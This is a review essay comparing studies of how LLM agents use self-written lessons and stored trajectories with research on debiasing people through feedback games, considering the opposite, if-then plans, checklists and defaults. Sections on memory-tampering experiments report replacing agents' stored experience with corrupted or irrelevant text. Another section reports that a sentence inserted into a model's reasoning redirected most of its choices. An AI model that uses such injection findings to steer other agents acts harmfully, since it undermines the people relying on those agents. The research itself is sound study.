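An agent that receives selected lessons has help noticing that a past case is relevant, which people find difficult. Gick and Holyoak studied this difficulty in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), using a medical puzzle. A doctor wants to destroy a tumor with rays, but rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. Only about one person in ten thinks of this unaided.

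Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The mines on the roads to it will explode under a large force, so he sends small groups along different roads to arrive together. Most of these participants still failed to solve the medical puzzle. When the experimenters told them that the story might help, about three-quarters or more found the solution. They had understood and remembered the story, but hadn't recognized that it applied to tumors.

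In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak looked for ways to help people notice the connection themselves. Stating the general principle alongside a single story made little difference. When people compared two stories with the same solution, roughly twice as many solved the puzzle without a hint. Those who described well what the stories had in common were the most likely to succeed. Stating the principle also helped once people had two stories to compare.

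A lesson that an agent writes after one failure resembles the single story with a principle attached. ExpeL's comparisons between successes at different tasks are closer to the method that worked for people, but its results with Llama-4-Scout show that comparing cases doesn't guarantee useful rules. Gick and Holyoak's participants also needed to see that two very different situations called for the same solution, whereas the agent with the calendar rule needed to see that two similar requests called for different ones. To see this, the agent needs examples where the rule fails as well as examples where it works.

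## When the lesson is in front of the agent, does the agent act on it?

An agent can have a lesson in its context and still not use it. In the largest set of experiments on this question, agents usually did about as well when meaningless symbols replaced their lessons. But agents can also follow stored text too closely and copy old errors into new work. Which of these happens seems to depend largely on whether the agent reads a full record of a past attempt or a short piece of advice.

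### Tampering with an agent's memory

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, measured faithfulness to experience, the degree to which an agent's behavior changes when someone changes the content of its stored experience. If an agent relies on what it reads, damaging the text should affect what it does. (This Zhao is not the one behind ExpeL.)

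The researchers tested ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, in which several agents share one store. They used 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nine benchmarks, including factual questions, mathematics, household tasks and website tasks. They altered both the trajectories and the condensed experience (the rules, summaries and lessons distilled from the trajectories) in different ways.

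| Change | Trajectories | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Heading stays, content goes | Heading stays, content goes |
| Shuffle | Steps appear in random order | Not tested |
| Corrupt | Not tested | Error markers replace some words |
| Irrelevant | Records from unrelated tasks | General remarks on another subject |
| Filler | Not tested | Strings of symbols replace the text |

In one example, the agent had to find out why a Russian grand duke's wife died. Its lessons included advice to look up a person's exact name when search results are ambiguous. The irrelevant version instead included the statement that art expresses human creativity and emotion.

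Altering trajectories usually hurt performance, especially on tasks that take many actions, while altering lessons usually had little effect on it. The table shows results for G-Memory with the model Qwen3-235B on the 134 household tasks in ALFWorld.

| Change to the memory | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| Agents' own trajectories emptied | 71.6% |
| Reference trajectories replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% |
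| Lessons replaced with filler | 77.6% |

The agents solved one fewer task with the filler. Larger models solved more tasks than smaller ones but were no more sensitive to changes in their lessons.

However, the comparison between trajectories and lessons is uneven. In the published example of a shuffled trajectory, the agent gives its final answer before it searches. In the irrelevant trajectory, the question is about someone's birthplace, but the agent looks up two mathematicians and answers "yes". An agent that imitates these examples will do badly, whereas an irrelevant lesson about art gives it no bad advice to follow. The corrupted lessons are changed too little, since most of the advice in the published example is still readable, including the part about looking up the exact name.

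Emptying is the fairest comparison because it only removes content. Emptying trajectories lowered scores more than emptying lessons on most tasks, so the difference is probably real. But the 31-point loss in the table overstates the difference, since some of that loss may come from the agent copying bad examples.

### When lessons are all the agent has

Agents might neglect lessons only because they also have trajectories, which contain more detail. ReasoningBank allows a test of this because it gives the agent only lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons and their heading lowered success on all four WebArena sites. But when Zhao and colleagues kept the heading and replaced the lessons with irrelevant text or symbols, success mostly stayed about the same and sometimes rose. They found similar patterns with Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models.

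If symbols preserve most of the benefit, the wording of the lessons probably isn't responsible for most of that benefit. The heading alone might make the agent more careful by indicating that it has relevant experience. ReasoningBank's instruction to discuss at every step whether to use each item could have the same effect. There is no direct evidence for either explanation yet.

The result doesn't show that agents ignored what the lessons said, because the experiment measured success rather than actions. Suppose lessons turn a share $h$ of all tasks from failures into successes and a share $d$ from successes into failures. Then

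$$\text{change in success rate} = h - d, \qquad \text{share of outcomes changed} = h + d$$

If both shares are 10%, the success rate doesn't move at all, even though the lessons changed the outcome of one task in five.

The WebArena sites are also fairly small tests, with 106 to 187 tasks each. At success rates near 45%, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 5 to 7 points per site, and ReasoningBank's original gain with this model was only about 8 points. The same pattern appeared with four models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but modest effects of the wording could still have gone unnoticed.

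### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues first blame the lessons, which are often vague or don't fit the task. They examined tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them. In 79% of these failures by Qwen3-32B on the shopping site, a lesson distracted the agent from what the user wanted. In other cases, agents trusted outdated assumptions about a page or drew conclusions without checking.

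For example, a user asked for the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent typed the brand into the search box and saw no Anker products on the page. It then cited a lesson about handling missing search results and told the user there didn't seem to be any. Without lessons, the agent pressed Enter after typing the brand, found several chargers and listed their prices.

Another published example seems to be mislabeled. The user asked about the refund for an order canceled in 2022. The agent without lessons reported $365.42, which was graded as correct. But another example from the same shop account dates the order with that refund to May 2023. The agent with lessons at least chose an order from 2022. Some of the failures blamed on lessons may therefore be grading errors.

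The charger example also complicates the claim that agents neglect lessons. An agent that cites a lesson while making a mistake has probably used its content, but unhelpfully.

The second proposed cause is that recent text dominates. Zhao and colleagues estimated how strongly each part of the context influenced a model's output. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Their score for a part $S$ of the context is roughly

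$$s(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\left\lVert\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert_2$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is low when the model considers its output likely. A high score means that small changes to the tokens in $S$ would noticeably change how likely that output is. This is a cheaper approximation of a method called integrated gradients.

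In Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, lessons consistently scored low, past trajectories scored moderately, and the record of the current attempt scored highest. This fits the idea that an agent responds mainly to what has just happened.

But the researchers calculated the scores only for the moment before the agent's final action. A lesson about where to start looking for a mug would have affected earlier actions. The score is also an average over tokens, so a long list of advice can hide the effect of a few important words. When the researchers emptied the lessons, the score for the leftover heading went up, which suggests that the score is a poor measure of how much useful information the agent takes from the text.

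The third cause is that some tasks don't require outside help. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-32B with ExpeL answered 62% and 48% correctly. With altered lessons, it scored 63% to 65% on the first set and 44% to 47% on the second. Altering the trajectories made just as little difference. Each set had 100 questions, so these gaps could be due to chance.

### When a lesson repeats what the model knows

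An agent's performance may also stay the same because the lesson recommends what the agent would have done anyway. Suppose an agent takes the recommended action with probability $p$ when it has no lesson. When it has one, it follows the lesson with probability $f$ and otherwise behaves as before. The lesson then raises the chance of the recommended action by

$$f(1-p)$$

An agent with $p = 0.95$ and $f = 0.8$ follows its lessons most of the time, while one with $p = 0.4$ and $f = 0.067$ almost never does, but the lesson changes each agent's behavior by only 4 percentage points. We therefore can't distinguish these agents by removing the lesson.

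Giving the two agents the opposite advice would distinguish them, because the chance of the original action would fall by $fp$, which is 76 points for the first agent and about 3 for the second. The appendix of the faithfulness study mentions reversing causal relations as one way to corrupt a lesson, but the published example only masks words. Most of the other changes removed advice without replacing it with bad advice.

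Many of ExpeL's lessons are probably redundant. A capable model hardly needs to be told to refine a search that returns unrelated results, and in ExpeL the model that reads the lessons also wrote them. This could explain why larger models were no more sensitive to lessons than smaller ones, since they may write better lessons but also need them less.

Models also appear to follow lessons when the advice differs from their usual choice. In Nakayashiki's experiment, lessons drawn from chance failures led some models to pick a tool they otherwise almost never chose. However, redundancy doesn't fully explain the ReasoningBank result. If the agent already knew everything in the lessons, removing the whole block shouldn't have lowered its success, unless the heading or the surrounding instructions were helping.

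### Knowing the right choice and making another

An agent may work out the right choice and still make a different one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this with a game. The model, Gemma2 27B, is in a room with several colored buttons that give random rewards, some higher on average than others. It has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible, so it has to divide them between buttons that have given high rewards and buttons it has little information about.

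A standard method for this problem, known as UCB, gives each button a score such as

$$\hat{\mu}_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}}$$

and presses the button with the highest score. Here $\hat{\mu}_a$ is the average reward from button $a$ so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the player has pressed it, $t$ is the number of presses in total, and $c$ sets how much to favor exploration. Buttons with few presses get a large bonus, and an untried button comes first.

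Schmied and colleagues told the model to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the correct button in 87% of cases. But even when its calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Its behavior resembles that of the students who recalled finishing past assignments late and still predicted an early finish.

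The researchers then trained smaller Gemma2 models with reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. The trained models collected more reward, and the smallest also tried more of the buttons. Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured the 87% and 21% on the model with 27 billion weights but trained only the models with 2 billion and 9 billion.

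Higher scores after training also don't always mean a model has learned to explore. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, 2026) found that agents trained to imitate UCB could outperform it by relying more on options they already knew.

Gemma2 27B came close to UCB's performance without extra training when the software made it try every button at the start. The model could use information about the buttons once it had some, but it often didn't press untried buttons to get that information.

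### Acting against reported facts

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested the model gpt-oss-20b in a small maze where it must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated what the model believed about its position and surroundings from its internal activity. They also inferred which positions it preferred from the moves it made. The belief-action gap is then

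$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

where $q$ is the estimated belief about the current state $s$, $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, and $g$ is the estimated value of that state. The gap is zero when the model's move is the best one according to its own estimated beliefs and preferences.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. The fall may well reflect better decisions, but its size means little because the estimated preferences predicted only 29% of the immediate moves and 45% of those made after reasoning. Guessing among four moves would get about 25%. The researchers also fitted the preferences separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

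In three selected cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked when the researchers asked in a separate query. Because the query was separate, the model may not have used that information when it chose the move. Three selected cases also don't show how often this happens.

A further experiment found that a sentence in the right place can have a large effect. Okcu and colleagues stopped the model partway through its reasoning, added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct, and made it choose immediately. In 201 cases where this wasn't the model's original move, they grouped the results by how strongly it was leaning towards its original move at that point.

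| Probability of the original move | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. Unlike a typical lesson, the added sentence named a specific move, appeared as part of the model's own reasoning and came right before the choice. The experiment doesn't show which of these advantages mattered most.

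### Reading correctly and acting wrongly

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested 17 fast decision systems and the reasoning model GPT-6.1 on 19,663 situations from simulated games, customer service, web tasks and coding. (This is not the Li behind SkillsBench.) Most of the fast systems choose from a list of actions in a single step, without writing out their reasoning. For each situation, the researchers asked the system for the next action and separately asked factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked.

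For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came after the system had answered every factual question about the situation correctly. These shares don't show that misreading is unimportant, because the systems read correctly most of the time, so most of their errors would follow correct reading even if misreading had no effect on action. One of them, JEV, answered every question correctly in 83% of situations, and those situations accounted for 73% of its errors. It acted wrongly 21% of the time after reading correctly and 38% of the time after misreading. Correct reading is therefore not enough to ensure correct action, but misreading is still a significant source of error.

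GPT-6.1 had the highest share of errors after correct reading, at 85%. But a check of all possible continuations showed that the action marked wrong was as good as the official answer in 34% of these cases in ALFWorld and 96% in a cooking game.

A more controlled test by Li and colleagues gives better evidence that agents have a separate problem with acting on lessons. They generated situations with an ordered list of rules, and the system had to apply the first rule whose condition held. The facts in the record fully determined the right action.

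| What the system received | JEV | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The record of past events | 79.1% | 92.8% |
| The relevant facts alone | 100% | 100% |
| The record plus its own earlier answers about the facts | 96.8% | 93.1% |

JEV could find the facts and apply the rules to them, but often failed when it had to do both at once. Collecting its own answers in one place fixed most of these failures. GPT-6.1 gained almost nothing from this because most of its errors came from misreading, and its earlier answers contained the same mistakes. The gap between reading and acting may therefore be much smaller in agents that reason before they act, which includes most agents that write lessons.

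Two other results suggest that agents act more reliably on an explicit statement that the rules are different than on a changed detail in a record. In the customer service cases, the researchers changed one detail in a record so that company policy required a different action. Four strong fast systems answered every question about the changed records correctly, but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of the matched cases. When the same systems were told outright that a cooking game's rules differed from the usual ones, they followed the new rules in 90% to 99% of cases.

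On household tasks, telling JEV the correct next step raised its accuracy by 16 points, while giving it the facts needed to work out that step raised it by only 5. A lesson that gives the next step may therefore help more than one that only records what happened, provided the step is right.

### When agents follow their records too closely

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, seem to have found the opposite of the faithfulness study. They describe an "experience-following property": when an agent retrieves a past task similar to the current one, its output tends to resemble the earlier one. The agents, running mostly on GPT-4o-mini, answered questions about medical records, planned a car's path or identified attacks on a network. Before each task, they saw one to four complete past cases, each with the request and the agent's response.

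Similarity alone is weak evidence of copying. Two similar medical questions often have similar correct answers, so an agent that ignored its memory would also answer them similarly. Xiong and colleagues therefore reran the driving agent with the same retrieved cases, but replaced its past responses with correct ones. Its success changed, which is much better evidence that the content of those responses mattered.

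Their comparison of ways to manage the memory points the same way.

| What the agent stores | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial cases only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every new case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| New cases that match the correct answer closely enough | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that saved every case did worse than agents that saved nothing new, and the difference was clear on the first two tasks. Errors in stored cases led to errors in new ones, which were then saved too. Deleting cases that had repeatedly led to poor results raised accuracy further, from 38.9% to 42.7% on medical records. However, choosing which cases to save and which to delete relied on the correct answers.

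### What might explain both results

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from treating a worked example and a piece of advice as the same kind of experience. Xiong and colleagues gave their agents complete past cases, and Zhao and colleagues also found that agents depend on trajectories.

That still leaves cases where short lessons did influence agents, such as the search for chargers and the lessons from chance failures. One hypothesis is that stored text has the most influence when it meets four conditions:

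- It shows or names a specific action that the agent can take now.
- It recommends something the agent wouldn't otherwise do.
- The agent can easily see that it applies to the current task.
- The agent reads it shortly before choosing, while it is still undecided.

A past case that closely resembles the current task meets the first and third conditions almost automatically. A general lesson such as "check your work carefully" may meet none of the four. The hypothesis would also explain why the added sentence in the maze had such a large effect. But the evidence comes from different models and tasks, and none of these studies varied all four conditions together.

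*Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the group behind the faithfulness study, compares when agents receive stored experience. Agents that could choose when to request it did better in nearly all settings than agents given it once at the start or at every step. They mostly requested it at the first step, and sometimes again after repeatedly failing to find an object. They tended to request it when the model was less certain what to write next.

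The researchers then either returned nothing when the agent asked for experience or supplied it at random moments instead. These are the results with ReasoningBank's lessons on household tasks and a simulated shop.

| | Lessons on request | Nothing on request | Lessons at random moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ALFWorld | 73.4 | 71.6 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, WebShop | 59.7 | 54.6 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, ALFWorld | 91.8 | 86.6 | 84.3 |
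| DeepSeek V4 Pro, WebShop | 53.3 | 50.9 | 48.3 |

Returning nothing when an agent requested a lesson lowered performance by 1.3 to 8.0 points in all 12 comparisons, which covered two models, two memory designs and three benchmarks. Most differences are small, but their consistency suggests that the content of lessons can matter when an agent requests them. With ReasoningBank, GPT-5.2 never requested a lesson, which fits the idea that strong models often don't need lessons on these benchmarks.

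The results for lessons given at random moments fit the hypothesis less well. Agents that received them usually did worse than agents that asked for help and got nothing, so lessons can apparently affect an agent that hasn't asked. Being undecided may matter more for whether a lesson helps than for whether it has any effect.

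## Which debiasing methods have worked in people?

Several methods have reduced biases in people, including practice with feedback, arguing against one's first answer, planning a response in advance and changing the situation in which people decide. But the average benefit of teaching is small, and there is little evidence that people who do better in training also make better decisions in ordinary life.

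Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomized trials with 10,941 students. Their main estimate pools 160 measurements from 41 studies. It is expressed as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{trained}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

where the $\bar{x}$ terms are the groups' average scores and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Training reduced bias by $g = 0.26$, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students, when 50% would mean no benefit.

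The true effect may be smaller. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and there were some signs that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

Some kinds of teaching seem to work better than others. Games had an advantage over lectures, and *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the researchers' commentary on the review, also reports that teaching several biases together helped and that overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits existing beliefs, hardly changed. The review's abstract is more cautious and calls for more research on which teaching methods work best. Experiments that compare methods directly give clearer evidence.

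### Arguing against one's first answer

People who have an answer in mind tend to think of facts that support it. Asking them to consider the opposite makes them look for facts they would otherwise miss.

Lord, Lepper and Preston tested two debiasing instructions in *Considering the Opposite* (1984) with students who had strong views on the death penalty. The students read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. In this situation, people on each side usually judge the study they agree with to be better designed and become more convinced of their view. The researchers told one group to be as objective and unbiased as possible. They told another to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if the same methods had produced the opposite result.

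Telling the students to be unbiased made no detectable difference, but asking them the specific question removed the bias. This is probably because they already thought they were being fair, so the general instruction gave them nothing new to do.

Considering the opposite also helps with anchoring, where simple warnings often fail. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) showed a used car to German mechanics and car dealers, mentioned a high or low price, and asked what the car was worth. The experts' estimates moved towards the price they had heard. That price had much less influence when the researchers first asked the experts why it might be wrong. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, cite a 2020 study in which the same strategy corrected anchoring in ratings of employees' performance.

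In these experiments, someone prompted people at the right moment to use the strategy. Following a prompt is much easier than remembering to use the strategy, especially for people who don't think they are biased.

Asking for too many counterarguments can also backfire, as Aczel, Bago and colleagues note in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* For example, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people to list ways a historical event could have turned out differently. Listing two had no effect on hindsight bias, and listing ten made it worse. People found it hard to think of ten and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome had been likely.

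### Practice with personal feedback

Many people never learn how biased their judgments are because nobody checks them. Training with feedback lets them make a biased judgment, see the error and try again on a new problem.

The best-known example is a set of computer games made for a US intelligence research program. In *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player is an amateur detective looking for a neighbor. In each of the three episodes, the player makes decisions that tend to bring out a bias. Afterwards, experts explain the biases and how to reduce them, and the player learns how biased each decision was. The player then does practice problems with immediate feedback.

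*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two such games with instructional videos about the same biases. After a single session, the games reduced bias scores by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two to three months later. The videos reduced them by about 19% at both points. Because the games were compared with videos rather than with no training, some of the improvement in both groups may have come from taking similar tests more than once.

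Good scores on a test don't show that people will avoid a bias when nobody has mentioned it. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested this with graduate business students in France. The students signed up to play the detective game, which the school offered as training in managerial decisions. In a separate course, they received an unannounced business case about a car racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day despite a history of engine failures.

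The case is modeled on the reasoning behind the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The story and the prize money favor racing, and a chart of past failures shows no clear link with temperature. Only students who compare that chart with a second one, of races without failures, can see that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold. Some students played the game before they got the case, and others played it afterward.

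| | Untrained students who chose to race | Trained students who chose to race |
|---|---|---|
| All 290 students | 72.2% | 58.8% |
| Played within three days of the case (94 students) | 72.7% | 48.0% |
| Played within one day of the case (50 students) | 85.7% | 50.0% |

Racing was the wrong choice, and trained students were less likely to make it. The original abstract put the reduction at 29%, but the abstract on the journal's website now gives 19%. The lower figure is correct, since

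$$1 - \frac{58.8}{72.2} \approx 0.19$$

In absolute terms, the training was associated with about 13 fewer wrong decisions per 100 students. Most trained students still chose to race.

The students picked their own training sessions, so the groups may have differed from the start. Trained students scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, though the training could have caused that. To reduce this problem, Sellier and colleagues looked only at students who had played shortly before or after the case, who were probably more alike. The gap between trained and untrained students on the case got larger, which is reassuring, but these groups are small, and the last row of the table seems to include only 14 untrained students.

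The trained students' written justifications contained fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07, and about the same number against it. So the training may have made students less eager to build a case for the option they favored. Or they may have decided first and then written arguments to match.

This result seems to conflict with the review's finding that confirmation bias hardly changes. One explanation is that the game teaches the fairly narrow skill of looking for evidence that would prove a hypothesis wrong. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, suggest that people could learn this as a trick without becoming more open to evidence against their own beliefs. The skill is probably easier for students to apply to an imaginary racing team because they have no personal attachment to it.

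The teaching method may matter too. In several experiments that Korteling and colleagues reviewed, a game reduced confirmation bias while a video about the same bias did not.

### Watching someone else learn

People can also learn from another person's practice. In *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020) randomly assigned 277 people to play a training game, watch another participant's screen as that person played, watch an instructional video or take a five-minute break. Before and after, everyone took tests of three biases: anchoring, assuming that other people are like oneself, and judging how likely something is by how typical it seems. In a separate test, people tried to identify which bias someone else had shown.

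| | Reduction in bias ($d_z$) | Improvement at identifying biases ($d_z$) |
|---|---|---|
| Break | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Video | 1.52 | 1.75 |
| Watching a player | 1.86 | 1.26 |
| Playing | 2.00 | 1.35 |

Here $d_z$ is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of people's individual improvements. It isn't comparable with the review's $g$ of 0.26, which is the improvement beyond that of a control group, divided by the variation in scores. The first row shows that taking a test twice helps a little by itself.

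Watching someone play the game reduced bias more than watching the video did, and nearly as much as playing. Observers benefited about equally whether the player they watched was good or bad at avoiding biases. Players and observers both saw decisions followed by feedback, which may explain the benefit. But the game lasted about an hour and the video half an hour, so the extra time could explain some of the difference.

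The video was the best way to teach people to identify biases, but it was the least effective of the three kinds of training at reducing them. Still, within each trained group, people who got better at identifying biases also tended to become less biased.

Yoon and colleagues tested everyone immediately afterwards, so this experiment doesn't show how long the benefits of watching last. In two further experiments, they spent a few minutes teaching people to average their own estimate with someone else's advice. Watching another person do this led people to use advice more, and combining watching with an explanation worked better than either alone.

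### Comparing examples

Gick and Holyoak found that people were better at recognizing when a solution applied if they had compared two stories that shared it. Aczel and colleagues tried to use comparison to reduce biases. They randomly assigned 154 Hungarian university students to two training groups and a control group.

In the comparison training, small groups of students looked for what different stories about the same bias had in common. They then recalled or imagined a situation where they might show the bias, suggested ways to avoid it and planned how to use them. In the simpler awareness training, students heard a presentation with the same examples and advice. Each training group received comparison training for some biases and awareness training for the others.

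Four weeks later, students who had compared examples did better than the control group only on a set of four statistical biases, such as trusting small samples too much. They showed no significant improvement on framing, anchoring, sunk costs, outcome bias or overconfidence. Even on the statistical biases, comparison training was not significantly better than awareness training ($p = 0.21$), although it took at least twice as long.

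The test had only one question for most biases, so it could easily have missed modest benefits. Aczel and colleagues suggest that comparing examples mainly helps when people lack a rule, such as the principle that small samples are unreliable. It may do less for someone who knows the rule but doesn't use it.

### Writing down what one has learned

The method most similar to an agent's self-written lesson is a short online exercise from *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020).

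1. The participant answers three questions that tend to produce biased answers.
2. After each question, the participant sees the correct answer and an explanation of the bias.
3. The participant writes four sentences about what they have learned.
4. Before the test, an instruction tells them to rely on reflection.

The exercise raised scores on a short test of questions with tempting wrong answers. For example, many people say that a runner who passes the person in second place is now in first, but the runner is in second.

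In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) repeated the exercise with a different test and compared it with other methods. They also added a shorter version without the explanations or the writing. The study had 3,667 participants, about 200 per condition. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five and the effect size $d$, which means much the same as $g$.

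| Method | Correct answers | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Control groups | 2.2 | |
| Full training | 3.2 | 0.58 |
| Short training | 2.7 | 0.31 |
| Justifying each answer in writing | 2.5 | 0.19 |
| Payment for correct answers | 2.5 | 0.18 |
| Writing about a time when careful reasoning paid off | 2.3 | 0.06 |
| Waiting 20 seconds before answering | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| Instruction to rely on reason | 2.3 | 0.01 |

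The full training was the most effective method, but neither study tested the writing alone. In the 2020 study, everyone who did the training also did the writing. In the 2022 study, the short version left out both the explanations and the writing, so either could account for the difference between 2.7 and 3.2. The short version also shows that people can improve without writing anything down.

Other parts of the 2022 study suggest that writing by itself has little value. One control group wrote four sentences about an object and did no better than the group that wrote nothing. Writing a paragraph about a past success with careful reasoning didn't help either, even though it drew on the writer's own experience. But neither task included feedback on a mistake, so a written summary might still help people remember a correction they have just received.

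During the test, people who had done either version of the training saw the message "Pause and reconsider your initial answer" with every question. The reminder probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, because people in the waiting condition saw a similar message and didn't improve, but the training might work less well without it. The test also came immediately after the training and used similar puzzles.

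People instructed to rely on reason reported doing so much more than the control groups did ($d = 0.93$), but their scores were practically the same. The short training raised scores without changing how much people thought they had reasoned. People's own reports are therefore a poor way to tell whether a method has worked.

### If-then plans

An if-then plan names a situation and what to do in it, such as "if I finish breakfast, then I will take my pill." Psychologists call this an implementation intention. Noticing the situation is meant to bring the action to mind, so the person doesn't have to remember a general goal and work out what it requires.

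In a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 tests, Gollwitzer and Sheeran found that such plans had a medium to large effect on whether people achieved their goals ($d = 0.65$). *The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) extended the analysis to 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when people put them in an explicit if-then form, rehearsed them and were strongly motivated to reach the goal.

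Most of this research is about carrying out intentions, such as exercising or eating better, but some of it deals directly with correcting biases. Stewart and Payne (2008) had people quickly identify an object as a gun or a tool after seeing a Black or white face. People tend to mistake tools for guns more often after a Black face than after a white one. Those who planned to think the word "safe" whenever they saw a Black face showed less of this bias than those who planned to think "quick" or "accurate".

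The plan to think "accurate" was also an if-then plan, so the format alone wasn't enough. The planned response had to counteract the specific error. The cue was also easy to notice, because the face appeared on the screen every time. A useful plan for confirmation bias is harder to write, because people seldom notice when they start to favor one side.

### Checklists

A checklist presents a rule at a fixed point in people's work, so they don't have to remember it or judge when it applies.

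In the most famous trial, Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item surgical checklist in hospitals in eight cities around the world. At set points before, during and after an operation, the team confirmed details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient had received antibiotics. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

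The trial compared patients before and after the change and had no control hospitals, so other improvements could have contributed. After hospitals across Ontario, Canada, introduced checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 of them in the three months before and the three months after each hospital's change. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

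Checklists may still be useful despite this result. Deaths were already rarer in Ontario, which left less room for improvement. Hospitals reported very high compliance, but a team can tick every box without making the checks. In a Norwegian trial that randomized when surgical departments started using the checklist, Haugen and colleagues (2015) found that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The mixed results are most likely because the benefit depends on how seriously teams use the list and what they were missing before.

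Surgical checklists are good evidence that a fixed procedure can help skilled people do what they already know they should do. They are weaker evidence that a list can correct a biased estimate, because they mainly prevent omissions and poor communication.

### Changing the surroundings

Another approach changes how a choice is presented rather than how people think. One way to do this is to set a default, the option that takes effect if someone does nothing. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. The share willing to donate was 42% when people had to opt in, 82% when they were donors unless they opted out, and 79% when they had to choose without a default.

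Defaults work even on people who have learned nothing about bias. Defaults use people's tendency to stick with the existing option rather than reduce it, so they can push people towards a bad choice as easily as a good one. Whoever sets the default has to know in advance which option is better, at least for most people.

Fasolo and colleagues reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias in decisions. Of these, 62 changed the surroundings, 32 tried to change how people think and 6 did both. Both approaches worked against many kinds of bias, but no experiment compared them directly, so it is unclear which works better. Changes to the surroundings have been tested more often in real workplaces and markets.

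Published results may also make changes to the surroundings look more effective than they are. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the full records of 126 trials by two organizations that test such changes for US government agencies. On average, the changes raised the share of people who took the desired action by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. Part of the gap probably comes from journals' preference for striking results. The government trials also relied heavily on letters and emails, and very few changed a default option.

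### How long training lasts and how far it carries over

Most debiasing experiments test people immediately after training, on tasks similar to those they practised. Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that tested people at least two weeks later, or that secretly measured their behavior in a realistic situation outside the training. They found only 12. All of them tested whether the effects of training lasted, but only Sellier and colleagues' study also measured behavior outside the training.

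There is fairly good evidence that the effects of training can last. Most of the games still reduced bias after eight weeks, and some did after twelve. Practising more than once sometimes helped the effect last. In one study, people who had played a game twice did better after twelve weeks than those who had played it once, although the two groups had done about equally well at first.

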